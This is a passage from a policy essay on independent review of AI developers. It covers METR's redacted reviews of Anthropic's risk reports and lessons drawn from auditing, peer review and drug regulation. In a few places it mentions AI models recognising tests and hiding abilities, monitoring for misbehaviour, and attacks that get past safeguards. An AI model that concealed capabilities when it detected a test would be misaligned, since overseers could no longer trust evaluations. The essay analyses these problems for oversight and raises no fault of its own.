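METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more harmful, because other experts might interpret the evidence differently but can't see it. One competent and honest reader would be enough if the evidence were clear. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

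Anthropic also narrowed METR's assessment midway through, dropping a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that division.

British MPs have since tried to see the full text. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested an unredacted copy. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the copy, and she accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. In a letter with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked that day for a confidential copy by December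 11. He argued that a good reason not to publish something isn't a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. His argument is strong because Anthropic had already shown the material to one outside organization in confidence.

### Which objections led to better evidence

METR got the clearest results when it asked for facts that Anthropic could look up in its own records. Its question about the chain of thought led Anthropic to correct a mistaken answer. The transcripts Anthropic assembled for METR led the company to find an incident it had missed, and then to run a far larger search. Published accounts describe the sequence of events in both cases, so METR's role is fairly well established.

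METR's part in other improvements is less certain. In May, METR criticized Anthropic for ignoring acceleration short of full automation, and Anthropic's August report covered it. In 2025, METR recommended testing how well Anthropic's monitors detect misbehaviour, and the August report includes a section on evaluations of its automated monitoring. Anthropic might have made both changes without METR, since its own staff also review these reports and its models were changing quickly.

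On some points, Anthropic mainly changed what it said. In October 2025, METR raised the problem that models can recognise tests, and in March 2026 it made this its main objection. In August, Anthropic acknowledged, as a limitation of its argument, that this awareness might be more common than it believed. Readers can see from this that they should be careful, but not how far to trust the alignment assessment. It would be unfair to blame this on reluctance alone, because nobody has a reliable way to build tests that a capable model can't recognise. Anthropic has less excuse for the staff survey, because it knew how to run a larger one, yet METR found that the revised report still lacked adequate evidence.

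### Whether more access brought more agreement

With only one reviewer, one developer and no comparison group, we can't establish that review caused any of these changes or that access caused METR's verdicts. Anthropic's models became more capable over the same period, which made it harder to show that risk was low. METR's stronger criticism in 2026 might reflect claims that were harder to support, better access, or METR's greater experience.

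With that caution, the series gives little support to the idea that closer access makes a reviewer milder. In the pilot and in the March, May and November reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk, although its access varied greatly. But its criticism became more serious. In 2025 it found the evidence reasonably complete, and by May 2026 it called the evidence inadequate. In November, with the most access it had yet had, it questioned whether Anthropic had reported a threshold correctly. It could make that criticism with confidence only because it had read the private version.

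The public's access to the evidence did not grow along with METR's. The redactions in 2025 were minor, but those in November 2026 removed most of what METR considered important. This may be hard to avoid, because the data that reveal the most about the pace of AI research are also what competitors would most like to have.

A fairer test of how access affects reviewers' findings would give the same argument to two teams, one with only the public version and one with internal data, and compare what they found. Anthropic came close to this in the autumn of 2026, when METR reviewed the August report under two very different sets of terms, but the two reviews covered different sections.

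## What does the audit model show about who pays and appoints the reviewer?

METR takes no money from Anthropic, but most auditors depend on fees from the companies they examine, and those companies usually choose them. Researchers have tested this arrangement in controlled experiments, so the evidence about auditors is much stronger than the evidence about reviewers of AI.

### How an audit works

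A company prepares its accounts under accounting standards, and its auditor checks them under separate auditing standards. The U.S. Code (*15 USC 78j1*) requires auditors to use procedures that give "reasonable assurance" of detecting illegal acts with a direct and material effect on the accounts. Reasonable assurance is less than certainty, and an error is material only if it could change a sensible investor's decision.

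In a financial audit, managers make the claims and the auditor looks for evidence that the managers don't control. If a company reports $40 million in the bank and a warehouse full of stock, the auditor asks the bank to confirm the balance and sends someone to count the stock. Auditors do this for every client, honest or not, so nobody takes a request for proof as an insult. A reviewer who asks an AI developer for its raw test records can't yet assume the developer will see the request the same way.

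Investors can sometimes sue over a careless audit opinion. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a separate oversight body has also decided who may audit American public companies, and it can investigate and fine those auditors. Liability gives auditors a reason to doubt the client, but they still have a reason to please it because the Act left the client paying their fee.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

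In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they check. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The rules looked strict on paper, since an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

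Many of the audit reports were made up. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the work cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but when independent engineers measured the same pollutant, 59% of their readings were over the limit.

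The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
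- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the whole improvement.

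About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants in the comparison group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

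Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect. The old limit of three years per auditor clearly hadn't been enough. That should worry reformers of financial auditing, because term limits have historically been their leading proposal, according to *Accounting's Big Lie* by POGO, an American watchdog group. POGO also discusses having a regulator, stock exchange or insurer assign auditors, which is closer to what worked in Gujarat.

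Gujarat has assigned auditors at random across the state since 2015, and plants pay a fixed price. India's national government adopted audit rules in August 2025 that also use random selection. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules bar auditors from any project they have previously consulted on. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

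The experiment worked partly because a second measurement could show whether an auditor had told the truth. Some claims about AI can be checked this way too. For example, a second team could rerun a random fifth of a reviewer's attacks on a filter. If the reviewer had misreported ten results, the team would have an 89% chance of rechecking at least one of them. But nobody can check an estimate of the probability that a model has hidden goals by measuring it again.

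The plants also had reason to fear an honest report. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of the plants that submitted audits. Honest reviews of AI developers may have less effect if no official acts on them.

Random assignment also needs enough qualified reviewers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. Few organizations can assess a frontier AI developer, and most of the well-known ones have already advised at least one such developer. A ban on earlier consulting as strict as India's would exclude many of the people who best understand the developers' systems.

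### Bias without intent

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known they were misreporting, since they invented measurements. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, studied people who may honestly have been trying to be fair.

Their first experiment involved 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined that they were working for an outside investor. Those in the first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second. Having the auditors work out the right treatment themselves before judging the company's version made no significant difference.

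The effect is modest, but the auditors had only imagined the client. They were also on their guard, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

In the second experiment, volunteers played the buyer and seller of a company, and each had an agent. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenter an estimate of the company's value. They earned extra money if it came close to the value a panel of experts had chosen, which was $14 million, so they had a financial incentive to set aside their client's point of view. Sellers' agents still estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents estimated $9.8 million.

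The agents knew that their role had affected their estimates, but they underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these amounts account for only about an eighth of the $7.8 million gap.

Bias did not differ significantly between agents on a fixed fee, agents who shared in their client's gains, and agents who hoped the client would hire them again, although the researchers had expected agents with more money at stake to be more biased. A third experiment, in which every agent received a fixed fee, varied how well agents knew their clients. Even agents who had never met their client leaned towards that client's side, and getting acquainted had no significant effect.

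These null results are weak evidence, because each experiment divided only 56 agents among six groups. The agents had also begun as advocates, while an auditor is supposed to be neutral throughout. Still, people can clearly become biased without a bonus, just by working on someone's behalf.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. If they are right, threatening auditors with prison has a limited effect, because people can't correct a bias they don't know they have. The punishment is also remote and uncertain, while the pressure to please the client is immediate.

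Gujarat's reforms are suited to preventing deliberate misreporting, and they may also weaken the auditor's loyalty to the plant, which no longer does the hiring. But neither these reforms nor refusing payment guarantees that a well-meaning reviewer will judge fairly after months with a developer's staff. Having someone with no ties to the developer judge the same evidence independently would probably help more against that kind of bias.

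### Auditing one's own advice

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work. Many accounting firms also did other work for the companies they audited. The SEC, the US regulator of financial markets, noted in a rule it adopted that year that accounting firms' income from this work had risen dramatically.

Consulting for an audit client creates two problems. A firm with a large consulting contract has more to lose by upsetting the client, and a firm that designed the client's bookkeeping system has to judge its own work when it audits the books. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act therefore bars auditors from providing certain services to the public companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations, financial information system design and outsourced internal audits. They can still give tax advice if the client's audit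 committee approves it in advance.

Free advice removes the first problem but not the second. SecureBio and UK AISI would face self-review whether or not a developer paid them.

Researchers disagree about how much harm consulting does to audits. In 2002, Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found more signs of earnings manipulation at companies that bought more consulting from their auditors. Later researchers showed that this result depended heavily on how they measured consulting fees and manipulation. Mark DeFond and two colleagues found that auditors who earned large consulting fees were no less willing to warn that a client might fail.

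Some accountants argue that consulting can improve an audit, because it teaches the auditor how the client's business works. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz found some support for this in 2004. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditors had fewer restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. They found no consistent link between restatements and fees for system design or internal auditing, two of the services that Congress had banned.

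The companies in these studies chose how much consulting to buy, so the comparisons are much weaker evidence than Gujarat's random assignment. For example, well-run companies may buy more tax advice. The case for the ban therefore rests more on the argument that auditors shouldn't review their own work than on proof that consulting corrupted ordinary audits.

The argument about useful knowledge seems stronger for AI than for accounting, because AI developers' systems are newer and outsiders know less about them. But a reviewer can gain much of that knowledge without designing anything.

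### The independent adviser on Nimrod

The Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, even though the adviser was separate from the company that wrote the safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that an exposed hot pipe had ignited leaking fuel.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team had completed the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry into the loss, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

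BAE had left many hazards "Open" or "Unclassified". According to a summary reposted by Parallel Project Training, it deliberately hid the scale of the unfinished work at handover meetings in 2004, which gave the project team and QinetiQ a false sense of security. QinetiQ's job was to check the work, but Haddon-Cave found that it had given its approval without reading or otherwise checking BAE's reports. He held QinetiQ partly responsible.

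Readers learn very little from an independent adviser's name on a safety case unless they also know what the adviser examined. Haddon-Cave noted in December 2009 that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. The ministry also agreed to create a separate authority for military airworthiness.

### Levels of assurance for AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

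| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Best current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | Risks across the company as well as in single systems | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
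| AAL-3 | Still fewer untested assumptions | The full range of the company's systems, processes and risks, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The least trust in the company | No deception by the company that would matter to the result | Not yet feasible |

At any level below AAL-4, a developer could pass an audit while hiding something important. Financial auditors also miss fraud, but they can ask a bank or a supplier for confirmation. An AI auditor often has no such outside source because the developer holds nearly all the records.

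METR's work inside Anthropic in autumn 2026 came close to AAL-2 in its access to private data. But it was much narrower than a full AAL-2 audit, which would cover the company's security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions.

Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting auditors' independence by disclosing financial relationships and imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of its authors work for organizations that already assess AI developers, such as METR and Apollo, and that would gain influence if auditing spread, though the proposals would also place limits on those organizations.

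### Checking a company against its own rules

A narrower kind of audit checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it will manage severe risks. In 2025, Aidan Homewood and colleagues examined the choices in these compliance reviews: who conducts them and when, what evidence the reviewers see, how they judge compliance, what they publish, and how their findings affect decisions about models. For each choice, they suggested a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach.

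They expected such reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but warned that they could be expensive, leak secrets or damage the company's reputation. A company could be ambitious about some choices and minimalist about others. For example, it could give a reviewer full access but have them publish nothing, which may reassure the board but gives the public no more reason for confidence.

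Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6. The law goes further than those in California and New York by requiring independent compliance audits. Annual audits begin in 2028 for developers that have revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors some protection. The developer and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must give auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Audit reports must cover any material deviations from the law's requirements, the developer's internal controls, and any conflicts of interest among the audit staff. They must also describe the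 information the auditors reviewed, which would make it harder for an adviser to approve documents it hadn't read, as QinetiQ did.

But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. The Act doesn't require random assignment, rotation or re-checks, and its civil penalties fall on developers, not on careless auditors. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of that revenue, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine.

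The Act also doesn't expressly stop an auditor from consulting for the developer it audits. Illinois is stricter with insurance companies. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Title 50*, the state won't accept an insurer's audited accounts if the accountant also provides the insurer with certain other services, which include internal audit outsourcing and management functions, according to the list reproduced by Justia. Illinois could model a rule for AI auditors on this one.

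Developers can redact the published audit report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and they can also redact the copy that state officials request. They must describe and justify what they remove as far as those concerns allow. The public may therefore have to trust the auditor as much as readers of METR's November report had to trust METR, even though the developer will have paid this auditor.

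### Auditing without a technical standard

The Illinois General Assembly told auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI reviewers still have no agreed standard for when a model is safe enough. Brundage and colleagues call even the standards for how developers should work with outside assessors "nascent".

Auditors could still find out whether a developer ran every test its framework promised, when it ran them, and whether it left out bad results. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for gpt-oss in advance but didn't share them. An auditor could check the dates on those thresholds and compare the thresholds with the scores, even if the numbers had to stay secret. The Illinois law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, except reasonable ones made in good faith. An auditor might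 have to consider whether a phrase like "not yet by a factor of 2" was misleading.

These checks don't require agreement about how dangerous a model is, so Cotra's doubt that claims about loss of control are ready to verify isn't an objection to them. For the same reason, they can't show that the model is safe. A developer could follow a weak framework perfectly and receive a clean report. Illinois requires the framework to describe how the developer defines its danger thresholds, but doesn't require the thresholds to be at any particular level.

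Compliance audits may even give developers a reason to make vague commitments. A developer can break a promise not to release a model that scores above 60% on a certain test, but it can hardly break a promise to make a "holistic" judgement. A developer can also revise an awkward commitment, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies can't rewrite accounting standards, because an outside body sets them.

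Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check developers against regulations and industry best practices as well as the developers' own policies. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that would have government-approved standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Until such standards exist, an auditor could report separately on whether a developer's commitments are precise enough for anyone to tell if it has broken them.

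## What does scientific peer review show about reviewing before the results are in?

A company's promise is most informative when the company makes it before seeing its test results. The same is true of scientists' predictions, because a researcher who has seen the data can usually find a hypothesis that fits them. Ordinary peer review does little to prevent this, since reviewers normally see a study only after it is finished. Some journals now review the plan before the experiment, and some rival scientists have agreed in advance on experiments that could prove them wrong.

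### How many errors reviewers catch

For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers about randomised trials, then sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

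Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If two reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of spotting any given error, together they would find about 49% of the errors. Three would find 64%. Real reviewers would find fewer, because some errors are easier to see and people tend to find the same ones. In all three papers, the error reviewers spotted most often was that the trial had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way. But fewer than 40% of the reviewers who didn't reject a paper had spotted it.

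Training helped only a little. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the same experiment, compared reviewers who attended a one-day workshop or used a self-teaching package with an untrained group. On the next paper, the trained groups found about three major errors and the untrained group about two. Six months later this advantage had faded, but 91% of the self-taught reviewers still recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained ones. Rejection was the right recommendation for papers this bad, but the training had a more lasting effect on how harshly people judged than on how much they noticed. A more severe verdict from an AI reviewer may likewise not mean that it has found more problems.

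The experiment may understate what reviewers can do. Its reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, they weren't paid, and some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject a paper. Barrett's team, which spent four person-months on Google DeepMind's safety case, presumably caught a larger share of its faults, but nobody knows how large because the total number of faults is unknown. Planting errors in a safety case and sending it to several teams of reviewers would be an inexpensive way to measure what share they catch.

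Reviewers also rate the same methods higher when the result is positive. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two medical journals read one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the treatment appeared to work. Reviewers were more likely to recommend publishing the positive version, gave its identical methods higher marks, and found fewer errors in it.

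### Judging the plan instead of the result

Registered reports deal with this bias by having studies reviewed before anyone knows the results. Researchers send a journal their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis. Reviewers can ask for a larger sample or a better comparison group while the change is still possible. If the reviewers are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow their plan.

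The finished paper then goes back to the reviewers. Under TU Delft's *Registered Reports Guidelines*, they check that the hypotheses haven't changed, that the researchers followed the procedure exactly, and that the data pass quality checks agreed in advance. Researchers can add analyses they hadn't planned, but reviewers must judge whether these are justified and sound. Reviewers are judging a study they helped to design, which is a form of self-review. They have less room to be lenient than an auditor would, because they committed to the design before anyone knew which result it would favour.

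*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

96% is too high to be an accurate record of what psychologists found. If every hypothesis they tested were true and each study had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, only 80% of the results would be positive. If only half the hypotheses were true and 5% of the false ones gave positive results by chance, the share would be 42.5%, close to the share in the registered reports. These inputs are invented, but no plausible ones produce 96% unless researchers or journals leave out many of the negative results.

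Researchers choose whether to use registered reports, so the format may not account for the whole gap of 52 percentage points. Someone who doubts a hypothesis has more reason to want guaranteed publication. This would lower the share of positive results among registered reports, though it can't explain why ordinary papers report so few failures. Scheel and colleagues say only that less selective publication, or fewer false positives, plausibly explains part of the gap.

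The evidence on quality has the same problem. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to review papers from 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers in psychology and neuroscience. The Center for Open Science, which promotes the format, reports in *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) that the registered reports did better when reviewers rated the papers on 19 criteria, but it describes the study as observational. Careful researchers may be more willing to show reviewers their plans, and their papers might have been better in any format. O’Mahony (2023) paired registered reports with closely matched ordinary papers in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*. Matching removes some differences between the groups, but it can't match researchers on how careful they are.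 A randomised trial could, and Nosek (2022) proposed one in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*.

Many researchers file a plan in a public registry without asking anyone to review it, a practice called preregistration. They often depart from these plans, so a plan restrains them only if somebody compares it with the final report. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 such plans with the articles that followed. Among the studies its authors could assess, 52% left out at least one hypothesis from the plan, 57% added one, and 18% changed the direction of a prediction.

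### Agreeing on a test with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design an experiment together. Before collecting data, they write down what each side expects and what each possible result would mean. The largest recent example concerned consciousness. Zimmer (2025) reported in *The New York Times* that a survey had counted 29 theories of it.

The Cogitate consortium tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when regions including the front of the brain broadcast it widely. Under integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself as a unified whole, and the theory's supporters expect to find that network mainly at the back of the brain.

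*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan, which leading supporters of both theories had endorsed. The plan gave criteria for passing and failing, and marked some possible failures as less conclusive because a weakness in the measurements could have caused them. The consortium registered its plans on the Open Science Framework, an online registry, under an embargo that it later lifted.

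Theory-neutral teams were supposed to collect and analyse the data, but they weren't fully separate from the theories' proponents. ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* lists Melanie Boly as both a proponent of integrated information theory and a lead investigator at a site that recorded from patients. Other people analysed those recordings.

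In the experiment, 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. Researchers recorded their brain activity by three methods, including electrodes implanted in epilepsy patients. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025).

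| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | The front of the brain must carry this information | The back is enough, and adding the front doesn't help | Both areas revealed the kind of image, but only the back reliably revealed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while an image stays on the screen? | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it lasts | A burst at the front when it appeared but not when it disappeared; some lasting activity at the back |
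| Which areas synchronise? | The front with areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | Areas within the back, throughout | The agreed measure supported neither theory |

The missing second burst was the most serious failure for workspace theory. The researchers had found such bursts elsewhere in the brain, so they doubted that their instruments were too insensitive to detect one. For integrated information theory, the worst result was the lack of lasting synchronisation at the back of the brain.

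### What the parties still disputed

Both sides claimed some success. *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, a reply defending global neuronal workspace (GNW) theory, argues that the burst when an image appeared confirmed an important prediction. It also objects that everyone could clearly see every image, so the experiment couldn't test the theory's central claims about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. That is a real limitation, but both sides knew about it beforehand. The Melloni protocol had left unseen images to a second experiment.

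Supporters of integrated information theory blamed the measurements. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for their prediction about synchronisation, compared with 472 at the front of the brain. They also complained that the consortium had loosened its rule for choosing electrodes after registering the plan. Ferrante and colleagues had disclosed the change and said that a stricter rule gave similar results. The written plan let both sides identify what had changed and check whether it mattered, though it didn't prevent the argument.

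The agreement didn't bind people outside it. Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with a theory of his own, reviewed the paper for *Nature* and doubted that it meaningfully tested either theory. He then helped write an open letter, with 124 signatories, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Lau told Zimmer that the results didn't seem to have affected the theories. Anil Seth, another neuroscientist, thought the most one could expect was that other people might change their minds.

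Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Scientists can leave a question open while they run more tests. A team that includes supporters of both theories has already planned further tests in monkeys and mice, described in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026). An AI developer has to decide whether to release its model, so an agreement about a safety test should also specify what the developer will do after each result.

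### The same steps for a safety claim

Suppose a developer says that its new model gives novices little help with a difficult laboratory procedure, and plans to test this by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. The developer and an outside reviewer could proceed as follows (all figures are invented).

1. The developer writes down the claim, the exact version of the model and a threshold. It might claim that the model raises novices' success rate by less than 20 percentage points.
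2. The reviewer objects to the test before anyone runs it. If about 30% of novices succeed unaided and each group has 25 people, the margin of error is about 25 points. The test couldn't support the claim even if both groups did equally well. With 100 people in each group, the margin falls to about 13 points.
3. Both sides record what each result would mean. The claim passes if even the top of the margin of error is below 20 points, and fails if the measured increase is 20 points or more. Anything else is inconclusive, and the developer agrees not to treat it as a pass. They also agree on a check that the test works, such as a third group with an expert tutor. If the tutor doesn't help either, the test probably can't detect help from a model.
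4. A third party holds the dated record, along with any test questions that the developer shouldn't see.
5. After the test, the third party compares the report with the record and publishes the result either way. The developer and the reviewer can each add their own interpretation.

In the second step, the reviewer looks for faults and helps improve the evidence at the same time. The same objection raised after the test would only have lowered readers' confidence in a result the developer had already paid for.

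The record binds the reviewer too. A reviewer who accepted the 20-point threshold can't demand 10 points after seeing a result of 12, so the developer has less reason to fear the endless requests that make applicants give up in Henry and Ottaviani's theory. The developer also can't switch to a more convenient threshold later. The threshold can be recorded and still kept confidential until the test is over, as the consortium's embargo shows. OpenAI could have filed its unpublished thresholds for gpt-oss with a third party.

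Safety reviewers shouldn't adopt scientists' habit of giving less weight to unplanned findings. Scientists do this because a researcher who tries enough analyses will eventually find something by chance. But if a tester stumbles on an attack that reliably gets past a safeguard, anyone with access can repeat it, even if nobody predicted it. Agreeing on a test should make a bad result harder to excuse, but it shouldn't restrict what reviewers may look for.

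### Where developers differ from scientists

A journal can offer researchers publication in exchange for accepting its rules. METR and Apollo have no such reward to offer, so a developer can refuse to register a test it expects to fail.

Developers control the model as well. A company could run a test privately, learn that the model passes, and only then propose that test to a reviewer. It could also change the model after the test, or bring the release forward so that nobody has time to object. Researchers can also look at their data before registering a plan, but outsiders can often repeat a suspicious experiment. Outsiders can't retest an unreleased model without the company's permission. A third party would need access to the company's test logs, and the agreement would have to specify which changes to the model require a new test.

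Publication isn't guaranteed either. Anthropic could have vetoed Jurkovic and colleagues' review, although it didn't. A journal's promise to publish a registered report would mean little if the researchers could withdraw the paper after seeing the results. Developers would have to give up their veto by contract before testing begins, with narrow exceptions for details that could help an attacker. Even when an exception applies, the third party should be free to publish whether the claim passed.

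Time may be the hardest problem, since the consciousness researchers first met in 2018 and published in 2025, while METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times in 13 months. Developers and reviewers could save time by agreeing on tests while a model is still in training, then reusing the design with new questions for later models, though they would still have to revise the tests as models improved. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the consortium's results reveal more about the limits of its measurements than about the two theories. AI tests have a similar weakness, because a model could recognise a test and hide an ability even if developers and reviewers had agreed on thresholds.

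## What happens when regulators advise the companies they judge?

Drug regulators often agree on a trial with a company before it begins, so they later have to judge the results of a trial they helped to plan. They also have more power over the company than a journal has over a scientist.

### What a drug company can ask

In *Scientific advice and protocol assistance*, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) explains what it will and won't discuss before a company applies for approval. The company sends questions about its plans and proposes answers. It can ask whether a trial will include enough patients, last long enough or compare the drug with the right alternative. It can't ask whether results it already has are good enough for approval, because the EMA will have to decide that later. The advice binds neither side, and following it doesn't guarantee approval.

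The FDA holds several kinds of formal meetings with companies during drug development. For a firmer commitment, a company can ask the FDA to agree in writing to the design and size of certain trials, under the procedure in *Special Protocol Assessment Guidance for Industry* (2018). Once the trial begins, both sides must agree to any change unless the FDA finds a substantial scientific issue that is essential to judging the drug.

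This exception worries companies. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* argues that the agreements lose value each time the FDA withdraws from one, especially when the trial is nearly complete. The FDA says this happens less than 1% of the time, according to Citeline's *Special Protocol Assessment Draft Guidance Adds Biosimilars, Not Much Clarity*. The American agreements come close to the advance commitment that benefits both sides in Henry and Ottaviani's theory. In Europe, the EMA formally stays free to ask for more, although companies would soon stop seeking its advice if it regularly ignored what it had told them.

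Both kinds of advice are tailored to one company. Prescrire International's *EMA's opaque advice to drug companies* (2018) argues that a public agency should set its standards in detailed public guidelines instead of giving confidential advice. The EMA replies that disclosing advice during development could discourage research. Since 2019 its assessment reports have included a summary of the advice and whether the company followed it, but only for drugs that win approval. Public guidelines would be fairer to competitors and easier for outsiders to check. However, companies need advice most when a product is too new for any existing guideline, as is usual in AI.

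### Do companies that follow the advice do better?

*Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency* (Hofer, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2015) examines 118 applications from 2008 to 2012 whose applicants had received the agency's advice. It covers three choices in each main trial: the outcome measured, the treatment used for comparison, and the statistical methods. The agency's advisers had found fault with 79 of the 118 trial plans, about two-thirds.

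| Advisers' view of the plan | What the company did | Applications | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Kept to it | 38 | 84% |
| Not acceptable | Changed it as advised | 50 | 86% |
| Not acceptable | Did not change it as advised | 29 | 41% |

The remaining company changed an acceptable plan and still succeeded. Companies that repaired a faulty plan succeeded as often as those whose plan had been sound from the start, and more than twice as often as those that left the fault in place. Advice also seems easier to follow when it comes early. Of the companies that asked for advice before their main trials, 22% did not follow it, compared with 36% of those that asked during the trials.

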